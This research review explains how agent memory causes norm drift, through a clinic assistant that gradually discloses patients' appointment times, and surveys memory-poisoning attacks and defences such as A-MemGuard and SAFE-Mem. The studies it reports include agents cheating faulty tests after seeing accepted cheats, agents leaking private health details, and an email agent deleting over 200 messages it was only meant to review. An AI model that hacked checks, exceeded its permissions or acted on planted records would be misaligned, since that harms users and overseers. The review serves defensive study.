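The record would also help if the mother complained. Suppose she had told the clinic in February to stop sharing her appointments. The first entry would show that the assistant relied on her old note and missed the newer instruction, so the assistant should check for newer instructions in future. If she complained instead that her daughter had told a neighbour, the entry would show no oversight by the assistant, and the clinic would have much less reason to refuse the next daughter who asks.

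## Drift: when accumulated precedents move the norm

*Drift* is a gradual, unauthorized change in the norms an agent acts on. Suppose one unlucky complaint makes the clinic's assistant refuse the next daughter who asks for an appointment time. If the assistant stores that refusal and relies on it later, it may also refuse callers the complaint had nothing to do with. This drift would make the assistant stricter, but most of the research is about drift that makes agents more permissive.

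Other changes can look like drift. A hundred more disclosures to listed contacts make the assistant's store much larger, but its norm is the same if it would still answer every request as it did before. Its behaviour can also change because its environment does. If the clinic opens a children's ward, more parents will write, and the assistant will give out more appointment times under the same norm. Comparing its answers to identical requests before and after a change shows whether the norm has moved.

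Moral learning is harder to separate from drift because the norm changes in both cases. If the manager reviews the assistant's recent decisions and adopts the norm behind them, the change has her approval and isn't drift. If nobody has reviewed them, the change is drift, even if she would be pleased with it. Once she finds out, she has to decide whether to adopt or reverse it.

### Three tests on a hard example

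In March the assistant gives appointment times only to listed contacts who have the patient's permission. In June a patient's daughter writes from a new number. Her mother's file names her as the driver and she already knows the day, so the assistant tells her the time. In August it tells a neighbour who knows the day, because the patient's file mentions "a neighbour" who will bring him. In October it tells a paid carer who isn't in any file, because the patient has dementia and has missed two appointments. By December it tells anyone who knows the day and claims to be driving.

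*Would the people with authority endorse the change after seeing the cases?* The manager might approve of all three decisions and still reject the December norm, because a violent ex-husband could also know the day and claim to be driving. So she needs to see cases the new norm would cover as well as the ones that produced it. If she reads the decisions in sequence, each will look like a small extension of the last, and she may accept the norm for the same reason the assistant did. It would be better to show her a December request first, without the history. Her endorsement also has limits, since she can't consent on a patient's behalf.

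*Does the norm still change if the cases come in a different order?* The clinic could start several copies of the assistant from the March store and give them the same requests in different orders. If the carer writes first, the assistant may refuse her, and the December norm may never develop. That would suggest the norm is partly an accident of the order. The test can't prove the norm right or wrong, because even consistent decision-makers can rank reasons differently when cases arrive in a different order, and one-sided complaints would push the assistant the same way in any order.

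*Can the change be traced to reasons?* Dementia and missed appointments are reasons to tell a carer when to bring a patient. The December norm is supported only by its resemblance to what the assistant did in October. The assistant could probably write a plausible justification for either, so a better check than asking it is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. For example, if the assistant is just as willing to tell an unknown carer about a patient without dementia, then dementia wasn't why it answered.

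By these tests, the October decision looks like learning, but the December norm it led to looks like drift. The manager could keep the October decision as a precedent, along with the reason for it, and reject the general practice.

### How small steps add up

A toy model shows how an agent can break a norm while following precedent at every step. Each request has a score from 0 to 1 for seriousness, and the clinic's norm allows requests up to 0.40. The assistant isn't given this limit. It allows any request within 0.05 of a stored approval, and it stores its own decisions. It starts with one stored approval, which the manager gave to a request scored 0.30.

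| Next request | Nearest approval in the store | Answer | Answer if only the manager's approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.30 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Allow | Refuse |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | Allow | Refuse |

The third approval breaks the norm, though it is as close to a precedent as the first one was. After n steps of this kind the assistant's limit is

$$L_n = 0.30 + 0.05\,n,$$

so fourteen steps would take it to 1, the most serious request possible. The model also fails the reordering test. The same three requests can arrive in six orders, and the assistant allows the one at 0.45 only if they arrive from least to most serious.

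The limit would still move with real requests, which wouldn't arrive so neatly. If they are spread evenly over the scale, each has a 5 percent chance of landing in the band just above the highest approval, so the limit moves about once in 20 requests. Passing 0.40 takes an average of e² − e moves, or about 4.7, which works out to about 93 requests. A busy front desk could receive that many in a few weeks.

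If only adjudicated cases count as precedents, the assistant never approves a request above 0.35, however many requests it handles. This is too strict, because the norm allows requests up to 0.40. If the manager approved one at exactly 0.40, the assistant would then allow requests up to 0.45, so she also needs to record refusals. With an approval at 0.38 and a refusal at 0.42, an assistant that followed the nearer precedent would switch from approving to refusing at 0.40.

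The model leaves out the assistant's written instructions and its training, either of which might stop it at 0.40 whatever its store contained.

### Agents that changed after gaining experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that the strategies an agent stores can weaken its trained refusals. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on a benchmark of software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4 percent of them without the strategies and 54.4 percent with the strategies in its context window. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

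That large drop probably didn't come from stretching a precedent. The strategies were for repairing software, so they presumably contained no earlier decision about malware. Advice on completing coding tasks may have made the model more likely to complete the next one. The comparison was with an empty memory, so any long text about coding might have had some of the same effect.

A second experiment tests something closer to precedent. It used 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed its past successes and offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. None did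 so without the history. The histories were designed to mislead, so the result shows how strongly a bad store can influence an agent, but not how often such a store would form.

Shao and colleagues also let a history develop by itself, as a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A norm can therefore move suddenly as well as in the toy model's small steps, and one rewarded exception may be enough. This was a single simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and only ten test requests each time.

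As a remedy, the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4. In the constructed cases, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Yao and colleagues' warning about past approval decisions was also a partial remedy.

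#### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update themselves with otherwise identical agents that couldn't. The agents were personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to her email, calendar, and financial and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, the self-updating agent first worked on ordinary tasks and could change either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then stopped the changes and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

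In the main result, the updated agents had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and their twins had none. The zero is partly due to the method, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the updated agent failed and its twin didn't. Across every version of the tests they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and their twins in 833 (24 percent). Those versions also came from the search for failures by updated agents, so even this difference may be somewhat too large.

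The updated agents also completed more tasks in the 720 tests, 47.2 percent compared with 35.7 percent. An operator who tracked only completed tasks would have thought the updates were working well.

One update resembles what the clinic has to worry about. After some tasks about family travel, Grok 4.3 added a standing instruction to treat health and financial details as shareable whenever a request involved family coordination. Later the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and it told him about her gynaecological check-up that morning, including the doctor's name and the appointment time. Her request had asked for "the complete context from my appointment details", so the instruction may not be the only cause, though the twin handled the same request safely.

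When only memory could change, the updated agents failed 37.1 percent of the tests found by search, often because a note no longer stated the context in which it applied. The failure rate ranged from 18.8 percent for Grok 4.3 to 70.0 percent for Kimi K2.5. Das and colleagues can attribute these failures to the updates as a whole but not to a particular note. To do that, they would need to compare the updated agent with a twin that lacked only that note.

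Kimi also overrode a safety boundary in 39.2 percent of its reasoning traces with updates, compared with 20.8 percent without them. A monitor that read the traces caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. Such a monitor would help a clinic with the third test, since it could show the assistant setting a reason aside.

### When early results decide the direction

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the order of experiences mattered. Eight copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, played a game in which each chose whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20 percent if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20 percent if too few did. The other copies' capital stayed the same. After each of three rounds, all eight saw the others' choices and payoffs.

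Training the model against collusion worked at first. One training method cut the collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent when collusion needed four agents to succeed. But when it needed only two or four, early successes drew in more agents in later rounds. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged the others, and the rate often fell almost to zero. The same trained norm therefore weakened or strengthened depending on how the first attempts turned out.

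Han and colleagues also tested a single agent on mathematics, where it could answer directly or use a coding tool that reduced its reward slightly more. The reward for solving a hard problem was large enough to justify using the tool if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. They trained Qwen3-4B to use the tool, then gave it a history of easy problems that it could solve without it. With no history, the model used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems and solved 59.2 percent. After five easy problems, it used the tool on only 17.2 percent of hard problems and solved 45.2 percent.

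The experiment used small models, and choosing a tool isn't a moral decision, but it shows how success on easy cases can lead an agent to repeat a choice where it is a mistake. Similarly, a year of harmless requests from daughters might make the assistant less careful about requests from ex-husbands. However, agents don't always drift from their training. In a bargaining game, agents trained to keep to their own side's aims seldom abandoned them over six rounds, while untrained copies and GPT-4.1-mini did so increasingly often.

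### Cheating that spreads once a check accepts it

In the collusion game, agents copied behavior that was rewarded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents also copy work that a person or a system has accepted. The 17 preregistered experiments used programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents could also read a file of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" if they passed the tests.

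GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt, which is the closest of these conditions to an agent reading its own store.

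Agents shown the same code copied a cheat in 96 percent of cases when it was labeled as accepted, and in 68 percent when a further line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This suggests that agents took the label as permission, although the check that issued it had no authority to change the rule. A label such as "resolved" on the clinic's old messages could influence agents similarly. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. The code showed them how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass, whether the example was accepted or rejected.

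#### Whether the habit lasts

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem if they stayed in the same conversation. With no teammates' work to read on the second problem, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, where the figures were 39 and 32 percent. This is somewhat reassuring about memory stores, but Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory would do lasting damage.

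In networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread, even without labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked better when the cheat had not already been accepted. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in a chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labelled as accepted. The clinic's manager would likewise do better to review a doubtful disclosure before it enters the store as a success.

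Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

These experiments show that training and written instructions don't reliably stop an agent from following a bad record. None of them graded requests by seriousness and saw an agent's limit rise gradually, as it does in the toy model, though a later part describes tests in which violations rise with the length of an agent's memory.

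### Does case law settle?

Courts have built norms from accumulated precedents for centuries. Judges have authority to develop the law, so gradual change in the law isn't drift in the sense used here. But if court precedents tend to correct one another over time, an agent's precedents might too.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, modelled this with a dog that bites a stranger. Let a be how aggressive the dog is and d how crowded the place was, each between 0 and 1. The best rule makes the owner liable for not using a leash when a + d is at least 1. The first judge hears evidence only about the dog, so she can set only a threshold A and hold owners liable when a is at least A. A later judge must respect that threshold but can distinguish the case, at some personal effort, by adding the place as a second factor. If B is the threshold that the second judge would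 have chosen in the first judge's position, the share of cases that the law gets wrong is

$$\tfrac12\big[A^2+(1-A)^2\big] \ \text{ before, and }\ \tfrac12\big[A^2+(1-A)^2\big]\big[B^2+(1-B)^2\big] \ \text{ after.}$$

Errors fall from 25 to 12.5 percent when both judges are moderate (A = B = ½), but they stay at 25 percent when the second judge is so biased towards owners that she would never hold one liable (B = 1).

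On average, the law improves if distinguishing takes little effort, even when individual judges are very biased. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo theorem, after Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another". But the law reaches the best possible rule only if every judge is unbiased, distinguishing takes little effort and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If one kind is more harmful, even an unbiased first judge sets a threshold that later judges can't fully correct.

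The improvement comes from the new factor. In the toy model the assistant never adds one. It only measures how far a request is from the last approval, so there is no reason to expect its decisions to improve. An assistant that noticed dementia or a missing permission would be acting more like these judges. But biases can cancel out only among judges who differ, and one model makes all the assistant's decisions. If every judge shared a bias towards owners, distinguishing would still reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors would favour owners as much as before.

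The model also assumes that judges add only factors that matter, but actual courts are less orderly. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) covers 461 decisions by American state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005 about one rule in construction disputes. Under this rule, a homeowner whose builder fitted the windows badly can't sue for negligence over the cost of refitting them, but she can sue over furniture ruined by rain that gets in. Most courts accept a few exceptions, such as fraud, but some have added others that most courts reject.

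For about twenty years the courts used fewer and fewer exceptions. By the mid-1990s unusual exceptions had fallen to about 10 percent of cases, but then they increased again. The researchers say that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had settled. They found no change in the economic environment to explain the reversal. A clinic should be similarly careful about concluding from a few steady months that its assistant's norm is stable. The refund agent's answers were steady for dozens of rounds before they changed.

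The states didn't move together either. New York courts applied exceptions in 16 percent of cases and California courts in 53 percent. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California but more common in Florida. Neither the judges' politics nor the way states chose them explained the differences. Niblett and colleagues attribute them mainly to courts distinguishing earlier cases in ways that other courts rejected. So distinguishing improves the law in the model, but in practice it kept the law from settling. The study covers only one rule in one industry, and a state's law can be settled even if it differs from its neighbour's.

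Experience helped somewhat, since in states with more than ten cases, the first ten decisions were more likely than later ones to use an unusual exception. Judges could also show that a step was controversial by dissenting. At least one judge dissented in 11 of the 57 decisions that relied on an unusual exception (about 19 percent), compared with 10 of the 114 that relied on an accepted one (about 9 percent). The clinic's assistant decides alone, so the record of its most doubtful disclosure looks much like all the others in the store.

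## Poisoned memories

A store can drift unintentionally, but someone may also change it on purpose. *Memory poisoning* means causing an agent to store records that will later lead it to act wrongly. Suppose a patient's estranged husband wants to know when she will be at the clinic. In April he gets the assistant to save a false record of having told an unlisted husband when his wife's appointment was. When he asks about his own wife in June, the assistant finds a precedent that fits his request.

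In prompt injection, a related attack, an agent mistakes text in an email, web page or document for instructions. The attack works only while that text is in the context window, so its direct effect ends with the session. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that poisoning, by contrast, needs only one successful write to memory.

An agent can also corrupt its own records by mistake. In February 2026, an email agent condensed its context, lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting, and deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) cite this case in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. They tested seven models that kept notes on changing permissions. Even without an attacker, the least safe way of keeping notes made up to 45.4 percent of forbidden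 requests look permitted. Agents that relied on such notes carried out the request in 99.0 percent of trials.

Unlike drift, poisoning is deliberate and may require only one record. It can still lead to drift if the agent follows the planted record and stores its own decisions as further precedents.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted record does harm only if the agent writes it (W), later retrieves it (R) and then acts on it (A):

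$$P(\text{harm}) = P(W)\cdot P(R \mid W)\cdot P(A \mid W, R).$$

A defence can reduce any of the three factors, but the first is hard to reduce for a false precedent. The clinic can check a false phone number against the patient's file, but nothing outside the store contradicts an invented decision, which looks like the others there. It also seems to come from the assistant itself. Cerruti and colleagues found that models treat an agent's own log as a source of authority. When the researchers fed the log back into the agent's history, the models wrote 171 permissions that rested on nothing else, compared with 4 when the researchers fed back neutral notices.

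Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks hidden in material that agents read during ordinary tasks. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The average success rate was 50.5 percent, where success means that the agent saved the planted memory. An average of 41.1 percent of the saved memories influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results puts the share of attacks that influenced a later session at about 43 percent for HERMES and 5 percent for OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search its memory.

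Both agents stored false precedents more often than false facts. OpenClaw stored false precedents 31.7 percent of the time and false facts 8.3 percent of the time. For HERMES, the rates were 73.3 and 64.5 percent. HERMES acted on the false precedents it had stored less often than on the false facts, at 35.5 percent compared with 42.1 percent.

Defences against prompt injection often miss these attacks because they look for commands. PromptArmor, the best of the four defences tested, detected 84.4 percent of attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 42.5 percent of those that resembled ordinary facts or past tasks. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. All these results come from one model, and in many of the tests the researchers had labelled the planted material as untrusted.

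*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems on sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The researchers added one poisoned text to a tool's output during the first task and tracked it through the remaining tasks. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Luna. The last column is for texts that another model refined against each memory system.

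| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Graphiti stored nearly everything but often retrieved only short facts that left the poison out. The attacks were also weaker when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks were more mixed. Agents then acted on the refined texts in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, although with Memora 45 percent of sequences still had at least one task where this happened. This is only limited reassurance for the clinic, because its requests resemble one another more than these tasks did. The attacks also targeted particular actions rather than norms.

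The planted material doesn't have to be false. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that individually correct but unrepresentative cases can lead an agent to write an overbroad rule itself. Schauer feared that an atypical dispute could mislead a judge in much the same way.

### Checking a record against others

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for records that conflict with similar ones. For each request, the system retrieves several related records and has the model work out separately what each one implies. It turns each line of reasoning into a chain of linked concepts and discards records whose chains differ too much from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a warning for the agent to consult before later actions.

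The A-MemGuard paper tests its defence on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, using GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. Every attack succeeded without a defence, while between 6.4 and 36.2 percent succeeded with A-MemGuard, depending on the model and retrieval method. Accuracy on harmless questions ranged from 1.3 points higher to 11.7 points lower than with no defence. The paper's headline figure, a cut of over 95 percent, fits the drop in retrieval of poisoned records better than the drop in successful attacks.

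The method assumes that most of the records are good. If the clinic's assistant had drifted for a year, a manager's correction might disagree with the other records, and the check would discard it. The check also needs other records for comparison, and the adapted version of A-MemGuard in the benchmark *MemForm* (2026) skips it when there is only one record, as there would be for the clinic's first case of a new kind.

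*SMSR* (2026) tested a similar check on planted norms, which were invented policies for a fictional company. The check compared the model's answers with and without memory and, if they differed, used the one produced without memory. Only 3.8 percent of attacks succeeded. But memory was the model's only source for the company's policies, so the check always flagged the planted answer. It would presumably also flag a genuine local policy, such as the clinic's rule about who may receive appointment times.

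### Requiring independent support

Agreement between records means little if one person planted them all. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attacked A-MemGuard with several copies of the same false memory. On GPT-4o-mini, 36.0 percent of attacks succeeded with three copies and 68.1 percent with five, because the copies had become the majority.

A system therefore has to count sources rather than records, whereas LiSA's gate counts reports regardless of who sent them. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that metadata reveals when records are coordinated, and that defences that check only the content miss this. The clinic assistant's later decisions also don't independently support a precedent that it could see when it made them.

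*SMSR*'s own defence limits the influence of any one record by drawing random subsets of the memory. In the test with invented policies, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against it, about twice the rate for the consensus check. But unlike A-MemGuard, SMSR provides a mathematical limit on the success of attacks, under stated assumptions.

Counting sources works the same way for a planted norm as for a planted instruction, because it doesn't depend on what the record contains. But it can delay the use of precedents in rare cases. If the clinic required three independent decisions before the assistant could follow a precedent, the assistant might wait years for a third request about a patient with a court-appointed guardian. A single ruling by the manager should be enough, so the system has to identify which records are hers.

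### Recording where a memory came from

Consolidation often erases the record of where a statement came from. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models turned pairs of histories into memories. In one history, the user stated something directly. In the other, the same statement came from a source that couldn't authorize its later use, such as a third party's report. Of 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method, 48 sometimes stored the unauthorized statement as if it had authority. According to *MemLineage* (2026), a summary of this kind can't be told apart from a harmless one without a record of its origin.

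Zhan and colleagues then had a model label each memory by the source that supported it. In a test of the whole process, the labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, while success on authorized tasks stayed at about 40 percent. Fifty of those cases involved an outside procedure that could become a standing rule, so the result covers planted norms. In a separate test that supplied the memories directly, correct labels reduced unauthorized actions from 50.3 to 5.8 percent, while mentioning the source in ordinary words reduced them only to 40.5 percent.

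SAFE-Mem makes finer distinctions. It ranks stored claims by how much they bind the agent, from description through attribute, preference and rule to permission. Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which is the position it would have if the agent accepted it, and an authority α(c), the highest position its source can establish. The agent may use the claim only at the level

$$\lambda(c) = \min\big(\kappa(c),\ \alpha(c)\big).$$

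The agent can take a permission, or anything weaker, from the user's own words, but only a description from an outside document. If a web page contains a rule, the agent can report that the rule is there but can't follow it as a rule.

Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with other defences on MPBench, counting an attack as successful when the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. These are their percentages for GPT-5.6-terra:

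| Defence | Successful attacks | Correct recall of what users asked it to remember | Accuracy on questions about long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 75.9 | 50.2 |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1 | 70.3 | 38.1 |
| MemLineage | 24.6 | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| TMA-NM | 2.7 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6 | 86.3 | 61.3 |

MemLineage tracks where memories come from but restricts only sensitive actions, so planted claims still affect answers. TMA-NM withholds everything derived from outside content, including most of what users had asked the agent to remember. SAFE-Mem's higher accuracy comes from storing people's original wording. With the same storage and no restrictions, accuracy was 64.9 percent, so the restrictions lowered it by 3.6 points.

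Attackers who knew how SAFE-Mem worked gained at most 1.4 points on the three models tested. SAFE-Mem doesn't help when an attacker persuades the user to endorse a claim, or when a false claim causes harm even as a mere description.

This defence suits planted norms well, but it would change how the clinic's assistant learns. SAFE-Mem gives an agent's output no more authority than the least trusted material the agent could see when it produced that output. The assistant made its March decision with the daughter's message in view, so the record could describe what happened but couldn't serve as a rule until someone at the clinic endorsed it. The same restriction would keep the false April decision from serving as a rule. However, a manager would have to review the genuine precedents.

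### Limiting who may write

A stricter approach is to keep a record of a permission only if everyone it cites was entitled to grant it. Cerruti and colleagues tested this on honest errors. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a coworker who wasn't entitled to grant them. Some false permissions survived because they cited the right person but misstated what she had allowed or omitted that she had withdrawn her permission.

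Telling the model to record only permissions from authorized people cost less but was less predictable. In finance, unauthorized actions fell from 45.9 to 11.8 percent without reducing legitimate ones. In cybersecurity, unauthorized actions rose from 10.5 to 20.4 percent because the instruction made the model produce more malformed updates. The software rejected these updates, so permissions stayed in force after people had withdrawn them.

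In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) combined a check before writing to memory with a second check at retrieval. Their attacks arrived by email and calendar invitation, and about 60 percent succeeded against undefended agents. With the strictest checks, the average success rate fell below 12 percent for three models and to 20 percent for a small Llama model. The agent they describe in most detail lost little accuracy. The attackers didn't know about the defence, so these figures may overstate its effectiveness. The second check removes behavioural rules that come from untrusted sources, including many planted norms. A false precedent contains no explicit rule, so the system would have to detect it by its source.

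Agents that serve several people can also limit which users a record affects. Li and colleagues tested a shared store of hospital records in which one user had planted misleading reasoning. The agent drafted queries about the wrong patient for 72.4 percent of the test questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of these queries because the patient numbers came from another user's records. It removed 2.0 percent of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, whereas giving each user a separate store removed 71.4 percent.

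Restrictions that prevent attacks can also keep an assistant from answering messages. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested a policy that blocks outgoing messages in any session where the agent has accessed the inbox. No attack succeeded, but the agents could do almost no useful work that involved both reading email and replying.

### Quarantine and rollback

A system that doubts a record can withhold it from decisions without deleting it. SAFE-Mem in effect does this with outside claims. On GPT-5.6-terra, it stored the planted memory in 38.0 percent of attacks but showed it to the model in only 1.1 percent, while an undefended agent showed it in 30.2 percent. The manager can still read a quarantined record and release it if it proves genuine. Ranking doubtful records lower needn't make an agent less useful either. *MemGuard* (2026) keeps the results of earlier checks with each record and uses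 them to rank or archive it. On programming and web tasks, it outperformed ReasoningBank by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Those gains depend on checking whether tasks succeeded, and a planted norm could pass such checks if it made callers happy.

Rollback, which returns the store to an earlier state, usually comes late. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm. The poison may have spread before the rollback. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents that acted on a planted text often saved new records containing it. With the refined texts and Graphiti, 17.5 percent of the later tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved only these copies, so deleting the original record wouldn't have protected them.

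A system can find the copies of a poisoned memory if it records what each memory came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, which links each stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired.

Another option is to rebuild the memory from the original history. When Cerruti and colleagues did this after every three batches of new messages, unauthorized actions fell from an average of 27.7 percent to 4.3 percent, and legitimate ones rose slightly. However, the model had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit could disappear quickly. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. These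 tests involved honest errors. After an attack, the clinic would first have to remove the planted message from the history, or the rebuild might put it back into memory.

Planted norms are harder to roll back than planted instructions. Suppose that by June the assistant has relied on the false April decision to give three other husbands their wives' appointment times. Those disclosures really happened, and the clinic needs the records to tell the patients. The clinic could keep the records as facts but stop the assistant from using them as precedents, provided it had logged which records the assistant had in view for each decision. Some of the three wives may have wanted their husbands to know, so the manager would have to decide those cases again.

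## Auditing value change that comes from memory

Suppose the clinic's manager discovers in December that the assistant gives appointment times to people it would have refused in March. Before she deletes anything, she needs to establish whether its answers to the same requests have changed, whether its memory caused the change, and which records were responsible. The callers may have changed instead, or the supplier may have replaced the model in September. She could also blame the model when the memory is at fault. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a case in which poisoned records in a shared memory looked like misalignment in the model. A clinic that made this mistake might buy a different model but keep the records that caused the problem.

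### Snapshots, probes and a twin without memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether memory changes an agent's behaviour. Counting violations over time isn't enough. They ran an email assistant with memory on an Enron employee's mailbox from January 2000 to August 2001. Its violations mounted, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, as Enron approached collapse and the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

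The researchers therefore kept the test cases fixed and varied only the memory. A *probe* is a fixed test case that an auditor puts to an agent at different states of its memory. The protocol has five steps:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first ℓ interactions of a stream of messages. This produces a snapshot of the memory as it would have been at that point. The researchers took one every 200 interactions.
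2. Put the same 40 probes to every snapshot. The memory is read-only during the test, so the agent can't store one probe and use it to answer the next.
3. Put each probe to a twin that has the same model and settings but no memory.
4. Count a violation as *memory-induced* only if the agent with memory commits it, the twin doesn't, and the unsafe content matches something in a retrieved record.
5. Rebuild the snapshots with the interactions in a different order. The researchers first shuffled blocks of 50 interactions, then shuffled every interaction separately.

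For a memory design a, the result after ℓ interactions is

$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U_a(x, \ell),$$

where T is the set of probes and U is 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation and 0 otherwise.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied this to eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and Enron mailboxes. Designs that searched widely through old records generally got worse as their memory grew, with violation rates reaching roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the simulated offices. The rate for a design that favoured recent messages stayed fairly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The probes were deliberately hard, each having led at least one design to a violation in a pilot run. On randomly chosen requests the rates also rose but were lower, so the probe figures don't predict how often an ordinary office assistant would go wrong.

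The upward trend survived both kinds of shuffling, although one design, which arranges its records in a tree, did much better when every interaction was shuffled. For most designs, the memory's contents mattered more than their order of arrival. The reordering test for drift differs because the assistant has to decide the requests afresh in each order.

#### What the violations were

In one example, an assistant's memory held a summary of two authorized severance payments, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Both earlier payments were correct, as were the decisions that misled Tian and colleagues' guards.

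Other violations were leaks of one person's details to another or answers based on outdated facts, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's norm has changed. To check whether it has, the clinic could count the probes on which the assistant refuses with its March store but discloses with its December store. It would have to use the same model and instructions for both.

A language model judged the office responses too strictly. It found 161 memory-induced violations in 855 pairs of answers. A person who checked all 855 pairs agreed with 81 of these and found none that the judge had missed. The reported rates are therefore upper bounds. If the same proportion held for the hard probes, a reported rate of 0.4 would mean an actual rate of about 0.2.

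Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise the rates equally at every length of memory, so the errors can't have created the trend. That is plausible for most of the errors but less certain for one common type, in which the judge mistook a person's own details for someone else's, because an assistant with a longer memory has more such details to repeat.

#### Agents that keep their memory in files

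A second set of tests used OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work inside a developer's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In a typical case, the agent writes a script to check that a service is running and saves a note about the procedure. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes passwords. These tests needed no judge because the researchers put unique fake passwords on the computer and searched the agent's replies, files and tool calls for them.

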